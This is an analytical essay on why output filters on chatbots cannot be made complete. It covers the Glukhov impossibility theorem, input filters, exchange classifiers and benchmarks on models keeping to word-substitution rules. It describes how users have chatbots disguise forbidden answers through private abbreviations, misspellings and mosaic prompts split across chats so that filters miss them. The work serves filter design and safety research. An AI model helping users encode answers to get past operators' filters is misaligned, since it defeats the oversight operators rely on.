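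Probability makes the difference clearer. Let s be the word that the filter sees, c the surrounding text and w a word that the writer may have meant. If the choice of s depends only on w, then

P(w | s, c) ∝ P(s | w) × P(w | c),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right says how likely a writer who means w is to write s. The second says how well w fits the surrounding text.

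Suppose that the rest of the recipe makes papaya twice as likely as pineapple. A writer who means pineapple is, say, 1,000 times more likely to produce "pinaepple" than one who means papaya. Pineapple is then 1,000/2 = 500 times more likely than papaya, and the normaliser can restore it with confidence. But if a user may choose any string for any word, and the filter has no information about that choice, P(s | w) is the same for every w. The formula then reduces to

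P(w | s, c) = P(w | c).

Papaya remains twice as likely, exactly as if the recipe had a blank in place of the word. The filter can still use the surrounding text, but the disguised word gives it no more information. Most real abbreviations fall between these two cases, because people tend to choose letters from the original word.

A larger dictionary doesn't solve this. Of the three rules that Pruthi and colleagues tried for unknown words, the first would leave "PA" as it is, the second would delete it, and the third would look for it in a longer list of known words, where this meaning does not appear. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for normalising social media posts by expanding common short forms, such as "pls" to "please", and leaving a word unchanged when in doubt. This caution avoids false restorations but leaves a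 private code intact.

A filter can learn a disguise once many people use it, as with "May 35th". The disguises in Huang and colleagues' training data include abbreviations and slang. Senders presumably have to reuse these, because recipients must understand the text without having agreed on a code.

None of these studies tested an abbreviation that a user had agreed with a chatbot. Their results suggest that normalisation would help filters catch the misspelled answers that Ablove and colleagues obtained from Chinese chatbots, if the misspellings stayed close enough to the original words. To catch an answer that uses a private abbreviation, a filter would still have to rely on the rest of the answer or, if it is an exchange classifier, on the conversation.

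## The argument that output filtering cannot be made complete

A filter that receives only the answer cannot look up an abbreviation that a user and a chatbot have agreed on. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) extends this difficulty to a theorem that a filter judging the meaning of an answer from the answer alone must permit every answer or none. The proof is short and valid, but its premises describe a worst case, and the theorem does not cover a filter that also reads the conversation.

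### Filtering by form and filtering by meaning

Let S be the set of all strings that a model can write within its length limit, and let P be the set of permissible strings, the ones the operator allows. A filter f then works as follows:

f(x) = x if x is in P, and f(x) = r otherwise,

where x is the model's answer and r is a permitted replacement such as "I am unable to answer".

The operator can define P by form or by meaning. Filtering by form, which Glukhov and colleagues call syntactic censorship, depends only on the characters in a string. A keyword filter, for example, might forbid every string that contains a listed word. Filtering by meaning, or semantic censorship, forbids a string because of what the reader can learn from it, such as how to make a pineapple salad. Trained classifiers are meant to filter by meaning.

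If the supermarket's recipe bot writes "PA" for the fruit, a rule about form permits the answer because the listed word is gone, but a rule about meaning still forbids it because the customer still gets the recipe. The theorem is about filters that enforce rules about meaning.

### The two premises

The argument requires a reversible transformation g, a rule for rewriting texts that always turns different texts into different texts. A reader who knows the inverse rule, g⁻¹, can recover the original. Exchanging "apple" and "pineapple" throughout a text is reversible, but replacing every "pineapple" with "apple" is not quite reversible, since a recipe with both fruits would list apple twice.

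The first premise is that applying g to a forbidden text leaves it forbidden if the reader knows g⁻¹. This is hard to dispute when the rule is about meaning. A supermarket that doesn't want its chatbot to give customers pineapple recipes would presumably still object to a recipe that misspelled "pineapple".

The second premise is that the model can apply any g that a user describes. This is a much stronger claim. Glukhov and colleagues concede that existing models may not satisfy it, but expect that models with tools for running code could.

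### The proof

Suppose that the operator permits some strings and forbids others. Then there is at least one permitted string a and one forbidden string b.

1. Let g exchange a and b and leave every other string unchanged. This g is reversible, because applying it twice restores the original.
2. By the second premise, a user can have the model apply g. If the model's undisguised answer is b, it now writes a.
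3. The user knows g and can turn a back into b. By the first premise, a is therefore forbidden.
4. But a was a permitted string, which is a contradiction.

So P, the set of permitted strings, must contain every string or none. The published proof pairs a group of forbidden strings with an equally large group of permitted ones, but a single pair is enough. It also follows that one forbidden string makes all the others forbidden, so P contains every string only if the operator forbids nothing. If P is empty, the filter cannot display "I am unable to answer", because that message could also be a disguised forbidden string.

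### The proof with four strings

Suppose the recipe bot can write only four instructions. The supermarket permits two and forbids two, and g swaps them in pairs.

| Undisguised answer | Supermarket's rule | Answer after g |
|---|---|---|
| Dice the apple | Permitted | Dice the pineapple |
| Boil the rice | Permitted | Grill the pineapple |
| Dice the pineapple | Forbidden | Dice the apple |
| Grill the pineapple | Forbidden | Boil the rice |

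Suppose a filter that must block pineapple instructions receives the answer "Boil the rice". One customer may have asked about rice. Another may have asked about pineapple and told the bot to use a word-substitution table, so that the answer means "Grill the pineapple". The filter should pass the first answer and block the second, but it receives the same three words both times. Passing them gives the second customer a forbidden instruction, while blocking them denies the first customer a harmless one. To be certain that no pineapple instruction gets through, the filter would have to block "Boil the rice", "Dice the apple" and every other instruction, because any of them could be a pineapple instruction in code.

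The filter lacks information here, so a more capable classifier would do no better. In the tests with split Chinese characters, by contrast, the disguised text still contained clues to the original, and some models could read it almost perfectly.

### A possible disguise and an actual one

The third step of the proof treats a string that could be a disguise as if it were one, regardless of how likely that is. Suppose one in 10,000 answers reading "Boil the rice" goes to a customer who is using the table. A filter that passes them all makes one mistake per 10,000 answers, while a filter that blocks them all makes 9,999. The theorem rules out a filter that never makes a mistake, but it gives no estimate of how often a good filter would make one.

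The g in the proof is also an odd choice for an attacker. A customer who can tell the bot to exchange "Boil the rice" and "Grill the pineapple" already knows the forbidden instruction. He learns from the bot's answer only which of the two instructions it would have given, which is one bit of information. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that attackers often do not know which outputs are permissible and would need a transformation that works without that knowledge.

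A general cipher is such a transformation. It can disguise a text the user has never seen, but the result usually looks like nonsense, which a filter could block with some false positives. With word substitution, the user needs to know only the words "apple" and "pineapple" in advance to receive a whole recipe they did not know, and the answer still reads like an ordinary recipe. So for word substitution the theorem describes a realistic weakness, even though the g in its proof is artificial.

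### When the filter also reads the conversation

In the four-string example, the customer had to give the bot the table. An exchange classifier receives that table together with the answer, so its decision has the form

f(c, x),

where c is the conversation. "Boil the rice" now arrives with two different conversations, and the filter can pass one and block the other. The proof fails at this point because it needs both cases to look the same.

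Glukhov and colleagues themselves accept that the theorem does not apply to filters that use several sources of information, which they call "global". They add that global filtering would require knowing how to filter inputs properly, in which case simpler filters on single strings could replace it. This argument is less convincing, because the request and the answer can each seem harmless when read alone. A request to call one fruit by another's name might be a vocabulary game, and only the answer shows whether it produced a pineapple recipe. Anthropic's red-teaming also suggests that reading the two together helps, although that evidence rests on a small number of successful attacks.

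The theorem becomes relevant again if the model learns g from something the filter does not receive. For example, a chatbot that remembers earlier chats could apply a code from last week to today's answer. An exchange classifier therefore has to receive whatever the model receives, including stored memories. Even then, it would have no access to a code the model learned in training.

The researchers presented a revised version of the paper, *Position* (2024), at the machine learning conference ICML. It concludes more narrowly that semantic filtering is impossible when the output could come from a transformation "known to the user but not the censorship mechanism". The researchers acknowledge that they concentrated on worst cases, and that nobody has settled whether AI safety needs guarantees or only good test results. They maintain, however, that attackers could use output transformations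 reliably.

### Rice's theorem and input filters

An input filter might stop the customer's instruction before the bot answers. Glukhov and colleagues have no impossibility proof of the same kind for inputs, and they turn to the theory of computation. A user's message can contain a program, or step-by-step instructions for rewriting the answer, and the filter would have to work out what these do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The theorem concerns Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory.

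The theorem builds on the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. No test can answer this question for every program. If one could, someone could write a program D that takes the text of another program and applies the test to see whether that program stops when it receives its own text. D would then run forever if the result is "stops" and stop if the result is "runs forever". When D receives its own text, the test is therefore wrong whichever result it gives.

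Suppose the supermarket forbids programs that print "pineapple". For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M with its output hidden and then prints "pineapple". The second program prints the word if and only if M stops. A filter that could always tell whether a program prints "pineapple" could therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such filter exists.

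Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this result "does not technically apply" to real systems, which have limited memory and bounded inputs and outputs. This exception is important for chatbots because a model always stops at its length limit, so the operator can let it finish and check the answer before the user reads it. The researchers also say that the outcome of complicated instructions can only be determined by running the model, and an output filter checks the answer after the model has run.

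In practice, it is still hard to predict from a message alone what a model will do with it. The researchers compare this to detecting malware whose developers actively try to avoid detection. The comparison is reasonable but is not a proof. The revised paper also states in a summary box that no algorithm can determine in general whether text is permissible, although the same section limits the result to programs.

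### Forbidden answers in permitted pieces

Letting the filter read the whole conversation does not help if the user spreads a request over several. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. A customer could ask in one chat how to prepare a fruit with a tough skin and a core, and in another for a lime dressing that suits fruit salad. Neither answer is a pineapple recipe, but the customer can combine them into one. This works against both filters that check form and filters that check meaning, because each answer is permissible on its own.

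In the extreme case, a user can obtain a forbidden text from a chatbot that has only two permitted answers. The user lets one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, and obtains the text one binary digit at a time in separate chats. By this standard, only a chatbot that always gives the same answer is safe. The method would be laborious, because at eight digits per character, "Dice the pineapple" would take 144 chats, and the input filter would have to pass an unusual request in every one.

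Asking for larger pieces is easier, but the user has to know which pieces are needed and how they fit together. The researchers therefore recommend assessing the risk case by case. The problem has occurred in practice, as attackers in the SaTML contest occasionally extracted a secret over separate chats.

### Approved answers, access controls and monitoring

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat filtering as a security problem. Security engineers often cannot remove a weakness, so they limit what an attacker can gain from it.

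The most developed proposal is to permit only answers that the operator has approved in advance. The operator writes a set of templates with gaps, each of which can be checked, and a classifier picks the one that fits best. For an email assistant, a template might be "[Sender] requests a meeting at [time]". In the 2024 version, ordinary software fills the gaps from a list of permitted options. A disguised answer would get through only if it happened to match a template, which is very unlikely.

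This last argument is about probability. By the theorem's standard, any approved template could disguise something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues avoid that conclusion because templates filter by form, and because they assume the user does not already know the forbidden text. Both points are fair, but the second would also weaken the impossibility proof, because the user's g in that proof contains the forbidden string.

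Restricting the model to approved answers would suit a small recipe bot. If the supermarket approved 500 recipes, the model would only choose a number, and one answer could convey at most log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits of hidden information. But customers could no longer ask for a recipe that uses up what is in their fridge. Glukhov and colleagues say that a strict version, with templates for inputs too, would turn the chatbot into a lookup table. Mosaic prompts would still be a concern because the operator would have to check combinations of answers as well as single ones, and there are 500³ = 125 million possible sequences of three answers.

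Access controls limit what a disguised text can do inside a larger system. Every user, model, tool and file has a trust level. A tool carries out instructions only from sources at its own level or above, and nobody can change a file above their own level. If the recipe bot could also edit the shop's prices, a customer's message could not trigger a price change, however it was worded. These rules work without a filter having to understand the message, but they protect only tools and data, and don't prevent harm from what a person reads.

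Glukhov and colleagues mention user monitoring only briefly, as another standard security measure. An operator who compares a user's chats might notice a mosaic that isn't visible in any one of them. The revised paper points out that a user can split the pieces across several accounts or publicly available models, so that no single operator has all of them.

### Later formal results

Later work has changed both the goal and the assumptions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) replaces the division into permitted and forbidden strings with a limit on how much forbidden information a user can gain. Only an increase in the user's confidence in a forbidden conclusion counts as a leak. The proposed defence randomises responses to stay within the limit. This goal fits the four-string example better. A customer who thought the two pineapple instructions equally likely gains one bit from the disguised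 answer, and the operator can judge whether that is too much. Because the limit covers a whole series of interactions, it also accounts for mosaic prompts, where each answer reveals very little.

The next result applies even to filters that read the prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If a prompt hides an instruction in such a puzzle, a large model may have time to solve it, but a much faster filter does not and so cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. This difference in computing power is realistic because operators want filters that use less computation than the model.

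Ball and colleagues also prove a result about output filters that receive both the prompt and the answer. For any model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that the second model's outputs are harmful but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. The proof shows only that such a model and standard of harm exist, not that a company's chatbot is like that model, so it does not rule out effective exchange classifiers for real chatbots. The researchers concede that the models they construct for their main result, on prompts, may behave in contrived ways. The abstract of a later version of the paper presents only the results on input prompts as the main ones.

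Ball and colleagues conclude from these proofs that filters without access to a model's internal workings cannot make it safe. The probe in Anthropic's production system has such access because it reads the model's activations. Neither their theorems nor the one by Glukhov and colleagues covers this probe, but that does not guarantee that it works.

The most recent result is in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint from November. The paper considers an idealised model that can write every finite string. For this model, a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and no permitted ones exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. If no such algorithm exists, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings.

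However, Amer and colleagues show that a perfect filter always exists in principle for outputs of limited length, because the set of forbidden strings is finite. Glukhov and colleagues had concluded the opposite for such outputs. Both results are correct because the two groups define "forbidden" differently. Amer and colleagues fix the set of forbidden strings in advance, so "Boil the rice" is either on the list or not. For Glukhov and colleagues, its status depends on what the reader can decode. A supermarket's filter could therefore be perfect under the first definition and still let through text that customers can decode into pineapple recipes.

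Amer and colleagues also show that such theorems reveal little about ordinary use. For any pattern of outputs, an operator could in theory list enough strings to cover nearly all of them, pass the permitted ones on the list and block everything else. This filter would let nothing forbidden through and would rarely block anything harmless. It resembles the approved templates on an enormous scale, but the proof does not show that anyone could compile the list.

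A low average error also offers limited protection against deliberate attacks. If a fraction α of uses comes from attackers, an attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ.

If one use in 1,000 were an attack and half of the attacks succeeded, a million uses would lead to about 500 successful attacks, even if the filter almost never made a mistake with other customers.

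Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that rules about meaning state a tolerated error rate, the expected use and the kind of attacker. China's 2024 technical standard tolerates some errors, but only in a model's answers to test questions, which do not measure how well a filter resists someone trying to get past it.

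## What substitution depends on, and when it is not possible

The impossibility theorem assumes that a model can apply any rewording rule a user describes. Real chatbots apply such rules imperfectly, and even a perfectly disguised answer is useless if the user cannot decode it. The documented cases suggest six conditions for substitution to work, all of which must hold for the same answer. Most of the examples below come from studies described earlier. The example about avoiding a letter comes from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested fifteen models on harmless writing tasks.

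| Condition | A case in which it held | A case in which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The request passes the input filter | Respelled questions to five Chinese chatbots | Anthropic's 2025 input classifier, which cut successful attacks from 14% to 2% |
| The model does not refuse | Qwen's model named China's leader before the filter blocked the answer | DeepSeek's model refused some questions |
| The user can foresee the trigger words | An answer about China's leader almost has to name him | ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" took users by surprise |
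| The model keeps to the rewording | Published answers from Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek | Models told to avoid a letter used it in about half of their texts |
| The filter cannot read the result | Reworded answers got past Anthropic's output-only classifier | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview read split Chinese characters almost perfectly |
| The user can read the result | SaTML attackers decoded secrets that the model had spelled out in words | A secret that arrived with its capitals changed left up to 64 possibilities |

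An operator can prevent substitution by removing any one of these conditions. The conditions also affect each other, because altering a word more makes it harder for the filter to detect but harder for the model to write and the user to decode.

### When there is no disguised answer

When Ablove and colleagues disguised a blocked word in the request as well as in the answer, the model had to recognise the altered word and still apply the rule to its answer. This worked against filters that seem to match words, but it is less likely to work against an input classifier trained to recognise coded communication.

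Rewording does not overcome a refusal. DeepSeek's model, for example, sometimes refused to say what happened during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that ended in famine. These refusals were inconsistent, so asking again might have produced an answer.

A model may also refuse because of the wording rule, whatever the subject. Vasileva gave models up to twelve rules at once, such as leaving out a word or writing a set number of paragraphs. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro failed a feasible task, about half of the failures were refusals. For the newer GPT-5.5 the share was 17%, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

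### Changing the listed words or every word

Substitution requires the user to know which words will trigger the filter. These words were not always obvious even in questions that an input filter had blocked, whose text was visible. Software that picks out names found none in 27% of these questions, and Ablove and colleagues had to ask their experts for likely words. It is harder to predict the trigger words in an answer that the model has not yet written. Guessing is harder still when the filter lists combinations of words, and a trained classifier has no list to guess.

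When substitution was "not possible", the researchers had models misspell every word, but they do not explain when that was the case. Perhaps they could not identify the trigger words. Misspelling every word also changes the words on the filter's list, so the user does not have to know them. The model can leave other words unchanged without triggering the filter. If a recipe has 200 words and mentions pineapple four times, a keyword filter that lists only "pineapple" reacts only if the model leaves one of those four unchanged.

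Misspelling makes the answer tiring to read. Most people recognise "pinaepple" at a glance, but short words are harder to recognise. A misspelled "fig" might come out as "fog" or "fg", and the reader has to work it out from neighbouring words that are also misspelled. An unfamiliar name with two wrong letters may be impossible to recover.

A filter can also try to normalise a misspelled answer by correcting the spelling before checking it. Chatbots rarely make spelling mistakes, so a filter could block an answer simply because every word contains an error, though this would produce more false positives. Restoring such an answer may be harder than restoring the text in earlier tests. Pruthi and colleagues tested their word recogniser on reviews with a single altered letter, so it could use the correctly spelled words nearby. If every word were misspelled, it would have less context to use.

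### One slip is enough

Suppose a user asks the recipe bot to write "PA" for pineapple in a long recipe that mentions the fruit 20 times, and the model applies the rule correctly 95% of the time. If the slips are independent, the probability that all 20 mentions come out right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

In the other 64% of answers, "pineapple" appears at least once, which is enough for a keyword filter to block the answer. The result depends heavily on the model's reliability and on the number of mentions:

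| Correct at each mention | All of 5 correct | All of 20 correct | All of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

But slips may well cluster, because a model can follow the rule without error in one answer and less reliably in another. If it is right every time in half of its answers and 90% of the time in the rest, the average is still 95%, but the share of answers without a slip rises to (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2 ≈ 56%.

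In Vasileva's results, the average success rate on single rules is a misleading guide to how often models satisfy every rule. With eight rules at once, models satisfied each rule 40.7% of the time on average. Raising that rate to the eighth power gives about 0.08%, but the models satisfied all eight rules in 5.7% of the tasks. Some models did far better than the average, and some rules were satisfied far more often than others. Vasileva found that a given model's failures on different rules were nearly independent, but this does not show that its failures on repeated uses of a single rule are independent too.

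A model can also break the rule by announcing it. Vasileva counted 210 answers that used a forbidden letter while restating the ban on it. A recipe bot that began with "Sure, I'll write PA instead of pineapple" would trigger the keyword filter in its first sentence. Most other slips with forbidden letters also came early, about 71% in the first fifth of the text. An early slip helps a streaming filter, because the user has read little by then. If the bot instead had an independent 5% chance of slipping at each of 20 mentions, the user might read thirteen disguised mentions before a slip became more likely than not.

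A classifier might not stop the answer at the first "pineapple", but the slip would be a strong clue to what "PA" means in the rest of the recipe.

A user can try again after a block. If the attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of five would produce a recipe without a slip would be 1 − 0.64⁵ ≈ 89%. The gain may be smaller in practice. When Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each task, their success rose only about two fifths as much as it would have if the attempts were independent, because the models tended to fail the same tasks again.

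### Models follow rules about words better than rules about letters

The rule closest to substitution in Vasileva's benchmark is to leave out a given word. A program checked every answer, so the scores do not depend on another model's judgement.

| Rule | Passed when it was the only rule | Passed across all tasks, with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
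| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Keep every word within a length range | 82% | 47% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |

These figures are averages over all fifteen models, and each text passes or fails as a whole, so the 98% for leaving out a word already covers every place where the word might have appeared. If each text had 20 such places, a model would have needed to be right about 99.9% of the time at each. But most words are easy to leave out of a text about renewable energy, whereas a pineapple recipe needs the word "pineapple" repeatedly. The rule also doesn't require the model to use the same replacement each time.

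Other tests found a wider range. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several small open ones, complied with a rule to avoid given keywords in 75% to 99.9% of cases, as graded by a language model. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had adapted too closely to a small set of familiar rules and had difficulty with new ones. A private code is new to the model, but replacing one word with another is a common request, so the finding may matter more for elaborate codes.

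Models are much less reliable at following several rules at once than at following one. The strongest model in Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5, satisfied a single rule 98.4% of the time, but with seven rules it satisfied all of them in fewer than half of the tasks. Twelve of the fifteen models fell below half with three rules or fewer. But the benchmark combined very different kinds of rules, so it doesn't measure how well a model would keep to a table of seven word replacements.

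Editing letters is difficult for most language models because they read text as tokens, and a common word may reach them as a single unit with no separate letters. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on tasks such as counting letters and comparing spellings, and found that the division into tokens strongly affected accuracy.

An older benchmark called CUTE asks models to make exact changes to words. *EXECUTE* (2025), which extends it to more languages, gives the example of swapping "t" and "r" in "there" to get "rhete". *Byte Language Models* (2026), a study of models that read text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, reports CUTE scores that fall into two groups:

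| Task | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
| Swap letters in a word | 3–18% | 99.5–100% |
| Insert letters | 17–32% | 99–99.8% |
| Delete letters | 24–41% | 99–100% |
| Swap letters in a random string | 52–90% | 99.9–100% |
| Swap whole words | 94–99% | 96–99.5% |

The lower-scoring models show the pattern expected of models that read text as tokens. They edit letters more easily in random strings, which break into smaller tokens than ordinary words, and they have little trouble with whole words. Replacing "pineapple" with "apple" should therefore be much easier for them than making an exact change inside the word. The higher scores of other models show that the difficulty is not inherent in language models.

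A user who wants a misspelled answer doesn't need the model to make the exact change it attempts. A model that attempts "rhete" and writes "tehre" has still altered the word. The disguise fails only if the word stays the same, which sometimes happens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) gave open models news articles with about 5% of the words in brackets, excluding very common ones, and told them to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 trials, the models sometimes replaced a word's tokens with different tokens that spelled the same word. For example, a model replaced the single token for "unbelievable" with three tokens that spell the same word. Larger models were not always better at the task.

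A filter that compares text would still match such a word, but one that compares tokens might not. MemFree, which Ippolito and colleagues built to prevent copying, checks for sequences of ten tokens, so it could in principle miss an exact copy that the model had divided into different tokens.

Models that reason at length before answering handle individual letters more accurately. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models could turn a text into a log of keystrokes and reconstruct a text from such a log. GPT-5 succeeded in 99% and 100% of cases respectively, while the older GPT-4 succeeded in 90% and 0%. On Morse code and simple letter-shift ciphers, GPT-5 got only 40% of the texts exactly right, but its output was on average 96% similar to the correct text. A recipe is still useful with a few wrong letters, but a password has to be exact.

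### What the disguise does to the answer

Writing in a disguised form can also make the content worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, under two methods of attack. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. Guessing among four options would give 25%. With the first method, the model therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and with the second it kept about half.

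Both methods also split the request into pieces that the model had to put back together, so rewording alone may not explain the fall. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to test the model with only the split request, with only the disguised answer, and with both. The figures are also weak evidence about private abbreviations, because neither method used a disguise that required the prompt to decode. Writing "PA" for one fruit probably has very little effect on a recipe bot's performance.

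The stricter the limits on wording, the more they seem to reduce the quality of a model's output. *Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, cites earlier research on Italian that found this effect even in leading commercial models.

Misspelling might also interfere with reasoning. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that typing errors in questions lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%, or from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on. Those errors were in the input, but a model's earlier output also becomes part of its input as it generates an answer, so misspellings in the answer could cause similar problems. A user who knows little about the subject may not notice that the answer has become less reliable.

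### Whether better models help the user or the filter

A keyword filter does not improve when language models do, so substitution becomes more effective against it as chatbots make fewer mistakes and need fewer attempts. Better instruction following can also help the operator, whose instructions may tell the model to keep something secret. At the SaTML contest, team Hestia found GPT-3.5 harder to persuade than Llama 2, but better at encoding the secret once persuaded.

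Classifiers built from language models can get better at reading altered spellings as the chatbots improve. Hou and colleagues asked models to restore texts in which similar-looking characters had replaced some letters. GPT-5 restored 91% of them exactly. Four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, closer to the size of many filters, restored between 0% and 12%.

However, a filter does not need to restore the text perfectly. The best of the four small models restored only 12% of the texts exactly, but its output was on average 94% similar to the original, which may be enough to recognise the subject. Special training also helps, as China Unicom's 9-billion-parameter model showed. The larger obstacle is the amount of reasoning required. GPT-5 used about 7,700 tokens on this task, compared with about 330 for GPT-4, and a filter that must approve each sentence before the user reads it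 cannot reason at that length. A user may be willing to wait while the chatbot disguises one answer, but the filter has to check every answer the service produces. Typing errors also lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy, which suggests that a model acting as a filter might judge a misspelled text less well even when it can read the words.

When a substitution is private, even a better output-only classifier has to rely on the surrounding text. An exchange classifier can connect the user's instruction with the words in the answer, as the chatbot does. Better instruction following therefore helps both the classifier and the chatbot, and the operator has to decide how capable a classifier it can afford to run on all its traffic. Anthropic's probe avoids most of this cost. It reads the chatbot's own activations, so it may also benefit directly when the chatbot gets better at keeping track of what "PA"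 means.
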